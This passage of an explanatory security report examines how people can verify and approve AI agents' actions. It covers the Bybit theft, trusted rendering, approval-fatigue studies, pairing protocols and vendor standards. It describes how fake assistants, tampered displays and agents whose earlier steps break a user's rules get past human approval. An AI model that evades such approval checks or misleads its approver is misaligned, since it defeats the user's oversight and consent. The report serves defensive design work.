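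European law applies a similar principle to online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking". The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, then generate an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The bank may accept each code only once, and it must protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process.

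The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a banking app could calculate the code from four things:

code = function of (secret key, amount, payee's account, one-time number)

The bank does the same calculation on the payment it receives. If somebody changed the account after the bookkeeper approved the payment, the two codes won't match and the bank will refuse to pay.

This helps even if her whole assistant is fake, because the bank's app shows her the payment the bank has received. She still has to compare the account number with a reliable copy, not with the fake assistant's summary. The protection also weakens if the assistant and the banking app share a phone that an attacker controls. For such devices, the regulation requires separate secure environments for the software and checks that nobody has altered it.

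Banks may skip the full procedure for remote payments of up to €30, within a limit on either their total or their number since the last full check. They can also skip it for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, though adding a payee to the list requires the full check. These exemptions spare customers a lot of interruptions, but an agent can make small payments quickly. One mistaken addition to the list could also expose the bookkeeper to a series of payments that she never sees.

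### Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency owners often keep their private keys on a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen and buttons. A computer prepares the transaction and sends it to the device. The owner reads the details on the device's screen and presses a button, and the device signs the transaction. Malware on the computer can alter the computer's display but not the device's.

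On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose staff signed the transaction that made the theft possible. Bybit kept the funds in a wallet that needed at least three people's signatures, and its staff managed the wallet through a website called Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers broke into the computer of a Safe developer and added code to the website. The code did nothing unusual until one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transaction from this wallet:

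1. The website displayed the transfer that the signer expected.
2. When the signer went to approve it, the attackers' code replaced the transaction with a different one and sent that to be signed.
3. The signer approved the request, and so signed the replacement.
4. The code put the original details back beside the new signature, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. With enough signatures, the attackers sent the replacement to the Ethereum network. It put a program of theirs in control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

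The transaction looked to the signers like a routine top-up of an online wallet from an offline one, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Requiring three signatures added little protection because all the signers relied on the same website.

Bybit's hardware device should have guarded against a deceptive website. According to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, the website displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to a Ledger device (CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* gives his account). Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices could have shown and found that some models would have listed the transaction's parts, including a long string of code and a value for the type of operation. That value was 1 instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer, meaning the wallet would run another program with the wallet's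 own authority. A signer who knew this could have stopped the theft, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type a month earlier.

Other models can't interpret this kind of request, so their owners have to approve it without being able to read it, which is known as blind signing. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers signed blind and trusted the website. A device that accurately displays a request can therefore still fail to protect an owner who can't understand it.

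The Ethereum Foundation and several wallet makers launched a standard in May 2026 to make transactions readable. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that anyone can write a description that translates a type of transaction into plain language. Independent reviewers check the descriptions, and each wallet maker decides which reviewers to trust. Ledger, the hardware-wallet maker that began the work in 2023, notes that the system changes only the display, not the transaction. The owner now depends on the reviewers to catch descriptions that are readable but wrong.

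Rivas and colleagues also suggest that Bybit could have run its own service to check each transaction against a set of rules. For example, a rule that allowed only ordinary transfers to Bybit's own wallets would have blocked the replacement transaction, whatever the signers believed they were signing.

### Consent Integrity

An approval request that an agent words itself can mislead the person who reads it. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, adapts the ideas behind signed documents and hardware wallets to agents that write and run code. He calls the result Consent Integrity and sets four conditions for every consequential action:

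1. Truthful rendering: trusted code works out the description from the action itself and ignores the agent's account of it.
2. Faithfulness: the description includes everything that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything permanently.
3. Trusted path: the request and the answer travel through a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer.
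4. Binding to execution: the approval permits only the action described, so nobody can substitute another one afterwards.

Describing an action in this way is called trusted rendering. In the bookkeeper's case, a program outside her assistant would hold the transfer on its way to the bank, read the account number from it and show her that number. It would then release only the transfer she had approved. A fake sidebar that altered the number could display anything in its own window, but her approval card would show the altered number.

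Showing users what they are approving is harder with an agent than with a hardware wallet. A payment has an amount and a payee, which are easy to display. A coding agent's action may be a command to start a program, and users can tell little from the command about what the program does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

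Weng accepts that no software can explain every command. If his system can't determine what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable and prompts the user to decide. The aim is never to present a consequential action as safe just because the system couldn't determine its effect.

He tested a prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. One lists ways to misuse standard Unix programs, for instance to read protected files or send data elsewhere. The other contains examples of ordinary use.

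| Prototype's result | Harmful commands (1,330) | Ordinary commands (28,798) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked as uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed without a flag | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype stopped nine in ten harmful commands, but for most of them it could only show the user a message that it couldn't interpret the command. It showed the same message for 87% of ordinary commands, so the message is very weak evidence that a command is dangerous.

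The prototype even passed a larger share of the harmful commands than of the ordinary ones. It has a list of trusted programs whose commands can pass without a prompt, and every harmful command that passed used one of them. The ordinary examples come from 6,503 different tools, most of which aren't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer interruptions but more missed attacks. Weng doesn't think a system of this kind can escape that trade-off, although better analysis had already reduced the share of harmful commands that passed from 15% to 10%.

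The 10% isn't the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker who knows the list can choose a command that passes. In practice, the user might also see fewer prompts than the 87% suggests, because an agent probably uses a few common tools most of the time.

Weng built the part that analyses and describes commands, and a check that refuses any action other than the approved one. He assumed the rest, including the total mediation that the design needs, meaning the agent can act only through the trusted program. Without it, an action could bypass the program and be neither described nor checked. He also assumed the trusted path, so the prototype doesn't show that a user's screen and answer would be out of the agent's reach. He didn't test the prototype with working agents or measure whether people understood the descriptions.

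Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a trusted display for agents that operate a browser. Their approval card appears in the browser's own controls, and its contents come from the form the agent is about to submit. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step, in 72% with a card based on the web page's labels, and in none with the trusted card. Agents completed legitimate tasks about as often with the card as without it.

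These results assume an ideal user, because a simple program stood in for the person and rejected every action that the trusted card marked as high-risk. Irshad and colleagues add that the card can't help someone who has been tricked into requesting the harmful action. If the bookkeeper types in a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice, the card will treat that number as her own choice. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill ran similar tests with simulated approvers for *Approve What, Exactly?*. They found that trusted rendering cut the success rate of attacks from 54% to 3%, and that using a second device brought no measurable improvement over a trusted confirmation on the same computer.

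### What people do with an accurate description

Real people do much worse than these programs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated rules. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of approval screen.

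| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

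People shown exact details, which a hardware wallet or a trusted card provides, still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. Many of the requests were harmful only because of something the agent had done earlier. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so an accurate description of this last step doesn't reveal the problem.

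The screen organised around the overall effect shows that the file was built from full invoice records. This screen had the best result, but its advantage over the log could be chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The volunteers also knew that their job was to judge requests, whereas people in HAT-Lab learned of the attacks only afterwards. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than someone whose agent nearly always asks for something harmless.

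### Approval fatigue

Wang and colleagues examined 21 products, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent is working. A single coding task can produce dozens of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

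The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its product. But its records of ordinary use fit the same pattern. Users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. However, in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code admitted that they still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

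Fatigue makes an approval weak evidence of what the user wanted, even when the signature is valid and the display is accurate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish the work, and that software shouldn't treat it as permission to make the same decision next time. Fatigue also limits Weng's approach. His prototype would have interrupted the user for 95.9% of the ordinary commands, and someone who faced that many requests would soon be as inattentive as the testers were.

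Anthropic has responded by asking users for approval less often. Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed each action by default for many Claude Code users. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. This suggests that it protects users better than their own judgement does when they are tired, but the user hasn't approved the actions it lets through. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, finds that commercial products offer little between constant requests and AI-based checks that users can't always control.

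Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. They may do this better when they are asked less often and each request covers more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plans are probably rejected over how to do the work rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

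## What would an authenticated channel between a person and an agent require?

A careful user can judge only the request on the screen, and an attacker who controls the computer also controls the screen. In *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015) worked out exactly when a person can communicate securely with a server through such a computer. They had online banking and internet voting in mind, but their proofs don't depend on what the server does, so the results also apply to an agent that runs on a company's servers.

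### Why a compromised computer defeats every protocol

The model starts with a person, a computer and a remote server. The server is honest and can do any cryptography. The person is also honest, but can't encrypt, sign or check a signature unaided. They can read, type, compare messages, join or split them, and make up random values. The attacker controls the computer, which carries every message between the person and the server.

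Suppose that the bookkeeper starts with no secret, and that somebody proposes a protocol to show her that she has reached her genuine agent. The attacker can defeat it like this:

1. The computer cuts her off from the real server and runs its own copy of the server's program, using keys it has just made up.
2. It shows her whatever this copy sends.
3. She follows the protocol and accepts the copy as genuine, because she sees just what she would see in an honest exchange and knows nothing that could expose the difference.

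The same trick works against the server. The computer runs a program that follows the bookkeeper's part of the protocol and always answers "yes". Because she has no secret, the program can send anything she could. The server then receives a valid approval for a payment she has never seen.

Longer codes, extra questions and stronger encryption make no difference, because the attacker's copy can go through the same steps. Basin and colleagues assume the person has unlimited memory, so any task that is impossible in their model is also impossible for the bookkeeper.

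A user can memorise a secret code to hide an instruction from the computer she types on. If she and the server have agreed in advance that "heron" means "pay the roofing firm", she can type "heron" without revealing its meaning. She can safely use the word only once, because typing it reveals the word itself to the computer.

*Human Computing for Handling Strong Corruptions in Authenticated Key Exchange* (Boldyreva, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents login protocols for a person who can do simple calculations with a secret. If the person logs in once from a fully compromised terminal, their sessions from honest terminals remain secure, but the protocols don't protect what they do on the compromised one.

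### Which devices make it possible

Basin and colleagues then add a device that the attacker doesn't control, which may be as simple as a sheet of paper. Its uses depend on whether the person can read from it or type into it, and whether it can exchange messages with the server. Those messages can travel through the compromised computer because the device can encrypt and sign them.

| Device | What it makes possible | What it still can't do |
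|---|---|---|
| A printed sheet of secret codes | The user can choose from a fixed list, and the computer can't read or change the choice | Send a message that isn't on the list |
| A small screen that receives text from the computer | The user can send any message, and the server will detect changes | Keep the message secret from the computer |
| A keypad with a route to the server | The user can send any message secretly and without changes | Show a secret reply, unless it also has a screen |
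| A screen with a route from the server | The server can send the user any message secretly and without changes | Send a secret answer of the user's own, unless it also has a keypad |

The code sheet comes from a voting system. The election authority gives each voter a sheet with a different random code beside each candidate, and the voter types in one code. The computer receives the code but not the name beside it, and it can't change the vote because it doesn't have the other codes. A bank could issue a similar sheet for a few regular payments, but no sheet could list every possible amount and account number.

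The small screen is more useful for paying an invoice. The device and the server share a secret key in advance, and the exchange works like this:

1. The bookkeeper types the payment into her computer, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays the payment with a short code calculated from the payment and the secret key.
3. She checks that the device shows the payment she typed, then types the code into the computer.
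4. The computer sends the payment and the code to the server, which repeats the calculation.

If the computer gives the device a different account number, she can see the change and withhold the code. If the computer changes the number later, the code won't match. The computer can still read the payment.

These results assume that she follows every step. She never has to remember more than three items and the names of the other parties, but she must read the screen.

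*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents: a service needs a trusted entity outside the agent's control to be sure that a person approved an action, but having one is not enough.

For an agent on a company's servers, the service that checks approvals can also be remote. A coding agent on the user's laptop is harder to control because it may be able to reach the program that checks approvals. Breckenridge and colleagues note that protecting local files with approval checks would need a local service isolated from the agent.

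### Pairing a device with an agent

A trusted device helps only if the service can identify the user's device and the device can identify the service it should trust. Pairing sets this up, usually through an exchange of public keys. An attacker who intercepts the exchange can replace both keys with their own, then read and alter all later messages.

Comparing a short code can expose the swap. For a phone and an agent's service, it could work as follows:

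1. Each side creates a pair of keys and a random number.
2. The phone sends its public key and a digest of its random number. The digest commits the phone to that number without revealing it.
3. The service sends back its own public key and random number.
4. The phone reveals its number, and the service checks it against the digest.
5. Both sides calculate a six-digit code from the two public keys and the two numbers, and the user compares the codes.

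If an attacker has replaced the keys, the two sides start from different values and get unrelated codes. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing matching codes. An attacker who tried once against each of 10,000 careful users would have about a 1% chance of fooling at least one of them.

Without the digest, the attacker could see the other side's values first, then privately try about a million keys until the codes matched, which a computer can do quickly.

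None of this helps a user who presses "The codes match" without looking. If 30% of users do that, the attacker succeeds against those users even if the code has 20 digits. A safer design makes the user type the code from one screen into the other device, so that software does the comparison. The phone's camera could also scan a QR code, which can hold many more digits.

The bookkeeper also needs to be able to trust both screens when she compares the codes. If the computer is compromised, the attacker can calculate the phone's code and display it on the computer, so the codes will match even though the attacker has replaced the keys. To avoid this, she could pair the phone at a bank branch, use a code that arrived by post, or rely on keys that the manufacturer built into the device.

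Matching codes also don't prove who is at the other end. If a user has downloaded a fake assistant and pairs her phone with it, the codes will match because nobody has interfered with the connection.

### What the channel must provide

The impossibility result, the pairing problem and the failures of earlier designs suggest seven requirements:

1. A display that other software can't draw on. Otherwise an attacker can show the user one action while she approves another, even if the button she presses is genuine.

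2. A way for the user to start the exchange. Anyone can imitate a request that appears unasked. An agent sometimes has to ask for permission in the middle of a task, but its notice could simply tell her that something is waiting. She would then open the trusted screen herself, with a reserved key or on the paired device.

3. A name tied to a key and a service. According to Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, agents currently identify themselves with "self-declared strings", meaning names they choose for themselves. The trusted display should take the name from its own record of the pairing. It should also name the particular assistant, because a company's key can't distinguish its official assistant from one that a customer has configured, such as "Plus 5.6".

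4. Proof of the sender. The agent needs evidence that an order came from its owner, and should treat everything else as information. Browsers can usually trace a script to a web address, but Christodorescu and colleagues find that the source of an instruction to an agent is hard to establish. They also warn against leaving such checks to a model. A check that works 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to find and exploit.

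5. Approvals tied to actions. The approval should permit only the exact action the user saw, as in Weng's Consent Integrity, and only once.

6. Revocation and recovery. The user must be able to cut off a stolen phone or a compromised agent. The service has to enforce this, because a compromised computer can ignore the order. Recovery needs as much protection as the original pairing. If an email link is enough to add a new phone, the channel is only as secure as her email account, which the agent may be able to read.

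7. Safety when the user checks nothing. Users often miss signs, as the browser studies found, so a forgotten check should stop the action, not let it through. She should have no password to give away, the bank should refuse payments without a signed confirmation, and a payment to a new account could wait a day.

Even a display that meets the last requirement cannot make the bookkeeper read what she approves. Spending limits and delays can only reduce the loss from a mistaken approval.

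A backup copy of a key helps a user recover from losing their phone, but the user could also give that copy to an agent. For this reason, Countersign, a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, has no backup, and someone who loses their device must pair a new one.

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) recommends that a failing agent return to a known safe state. It should also be possible to restore or discard the agent after an attack. Replacing a compromised agent's keys would not remove a false note about the roofing firm's bank from its memory.

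### How the main designs compare

The table compares the main designs against the four attackers, starting with the one who has least control over the user's device.

| Design | Web page | Extension or app | Malware in the operating system | Someone relaying messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention key | Works if the user presses it | Works if the user presses it and the extension can't alter the panel that opens | Fails | No help; the key doesn't identify the service |
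| Browser sign | Works only if the user notices it | Fails when the extension changes a page at the genuine address | Fails | Works only if the user notices the wrong address |
| Passkey | Protects the login, but not files or messages | Little help once the user has logged in | Can't stop misuse of an open session | Stops a relayed login |
| Attestation of the service | No help; a fake page leaves out the check | No help; a fake assistant leaves out the check | Fails; malware can fake the result | Works if a genuine program does the check |
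| Trusted rendering on the same machine | Shows the real action | Shows the real action if the extension can't reach the display | Fails, unless separate hardware controls the display | Works if the service checks that the approval matches the action |
| Separate device | Shows the real action | Shows the real action | Shows the real action if the device and its pairing are sound | Works if the service checks that the approval matches the action |

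Trusted rendering and a separate device differ mainly in how well they protect against malware, so the extra device is worth having when the computer may be compromised.

Both designs protect only actions that need approval, so a fake assistant can still collect files or give bad advice.

Many familiar security devices would not be enough. Breckenridge and colleagues examined whether existing products could prove that a person had approved a particular action. A standard security key has a trusted button and a well-protected signing key, but no screen, so its owner can't see what they are approving. Codes sent by text message or email and authenticator apps that generate login codes also fail.

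A bank card reader with its own screen and keypad passes if the customer doesn't help the agent get around it. Ledger's hardware wallets pass even if the customer does help, but only with a special app that the researchers wrote.

Countersign also runs on ordinary phones. It displays the action and signs it after the user scans their fingerprint or face. On Android, the service can check that the signing key is in secure hardware, that each use of the key needs one of these scans, and that nobody has modified the phone's system.

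The fingerprint sensor doesn't detect what is on the screen, so this design still relies on Android to display the right action. The iPhone version relies on its operating system even more, because Apple gives the service no equivalent way to check whether the system has been modified.

### A browser assistant, a messaging account and a voice

A browser can meet most of the requirements because web pages can't draw over its controls. The assistant's panel is more vulnerable because it may contain an ordinary web page from the provider. The Chrome flaw let an extension alter that page inside the genuine panel. The browser should therefore draw the assistant's name and the approval card itself, and treat the rest of the panel as untrusted.

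The browser could also distinguish the user's commands from an extension's. It receives her clicks and key presses before any page does, so it can record which commands followed a real action by her. If it also refused to send files to an unpaired assistant, a fake sidebar would have to persuade her to pair it first, and the browser could warn her then. Malware in the operating system could still defeat these protections, so large payments should need confirmation on another device.

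In a messaging app, the messaging company controls the screen and the account names, so the agent's provider can't reserve any part of the display. An approval card is a message like any other, and an imposter can copy it. The chat is suitable for questions and low-risk tasks. For anything else, the agent should ask the user to open the provider's or bank's own app. It shouldn't send a link, because users who get used to such links will follow an imposter's too.

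A user who first finds the agent by searching for its name may choose an imposter, so the provider's app could open the right conversation for her. The messaging app could then save the agent account's permanent ID under a petname, a private name she chooses, and the agent could record her account's permanent ID. If someone steals her phone, she needs a way to use another device to tell the provider to stop accepting orders from her account.

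A smart speaker with no screen fails the first requirement. It can read out an account number, but few people would notice one wrong digit by ear. Recordings and cloned voices also make the user's voice poor evidence of who gave an order, so a physical button would be a better start than a wake word.

Secret codes are a partial solution. The user's phone could show a new random code beside each of a few choices, such as "unlock the door" or "pay the usual electricity bill", and the user would read aloud the code for the one they want. Anyone in the room could hear the code, but it would work only once. For any other payment, approving the details on the phone would be simpler.

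### What makers have shipped and announced

Under the principles Microsoft has announced for Windows, agents have their own accounts and limited privileges, and must carry a signature from a trusted source. Microsoft can revoke or block a signature, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Responds To Security Concerns Over Windows 11's Agentic AI Shift*. This partly meets the revocation requirement, but a signature doesn't show the user that the panel on the screen belongs to the signed agent.

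Microsoft says that in a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that works on users' files, users could watch the agent and take over at any time, and the agent might ask for extra approval before sensitive steps. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* describes separate file permissions for each agent, which users can grant once, grant always or refuse. Microsoft has also announced a broader plan to make the behaviour of apps and agents visible and let users reverse their decisions, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Windows Baseline Security Mode and User Transparency and Consent*.

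The plan closest to a trusted path is session isolation, described in Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). It runs an agent under a separate account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Microsoft says this reduces interface spoofing and false input. It also says Windows can then record whether the person or the agent took an action, which would help with logs that don't distinguish between the two.

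Microsoft announced an early preview in June 2026 and said the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. The design protects the user's desktop from an agent inside the isolated session. It wouldn't stop SquareX's attack, because the fake sidebar is in the user's own browser, outside the isolated session.

ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that company administrators can find 60 types of agent on Windows computers and restrict those they haven't approved. Microsoft (2026) says organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in its management system, Agent 365, by November. An administrator's list could help an employee avoid an unapproved assistant, but it wouldn't help a self-employed bookkeeper, who has no administrator.

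Browser and agent makers have focused on asking users to confirm risky actions, as in Chrome's agent and ChatGPT Wallet. These confirmations limit what a genuine agent can do without the user's approval, but they protect against a fake agent only if the company taking the payment requires them.

Several of these makers are also working on shared standards. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication and work on agent payments that starts from designs by Google and Mastercard. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the working group. One of its tasks is to clearly separate actions that a user starts from those that an agent starts.

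Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* lists three aims: letting users authorise an agent's actions without exposing their passwords, letting services confirm which user an agent acts for, and verifying agents' payments. These aims mostly concern what the service can verify. None directly addresses how a user can recognise the genuine assistant on a screen, although better authorisation would make a fake less profitable.

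The work is still at an early stage. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says there is "no consistent way to verify user intent". In September its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

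Smaller companies are offering ways to prove that a person was present. *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* (McConvey, 2026) describes a proposed protocol that links evidence of a person's presence and approval to a machine-readable action. This would tie the approval to one action, but the person would still need a trustworthy screen.

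### What the added devices and steps cost users

Dedicated hardware costs money, and the user has to carry it. A phone avoids both problems, but it is no longer a separate device if the user also runs the assistant on it.

Checking also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a request with exact details typically took 23.4 seconds. At that rate, 50 approvals a day would take nearly 20 minutes, while five would take about two. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that requests users click through can create an "illusion of oversight". A trusted device would be better reserved for a few serious actions, such as paying a new account or adding another device.

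Short-lived permissions have a similar drawback. An agent that loses its access after each task gives an attacker less to exploit, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that this makes recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, less convenient. A standing permission with a narrow limit would save the user from approving the same job each day.

Losing a device can be more disruptive than forgetting a password. A user without a backup key must pair a replacement, possibly by visiting a branch or waiting for a letter, and may be unable to make urgent payments until then. A second device, paired in advance and kept somewhere safe, would avoid the wait but give a thief another device to steal.

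Blind people may need a screen reader, but the accessibility features it uses can also let other apps read the screen and press its buttons. Countersign accepts that other apps may read the request, and requires a fingerprint or face scan because software can imitate a tap. Blocking the accessibility features would keep the request private but shut out people who need them.
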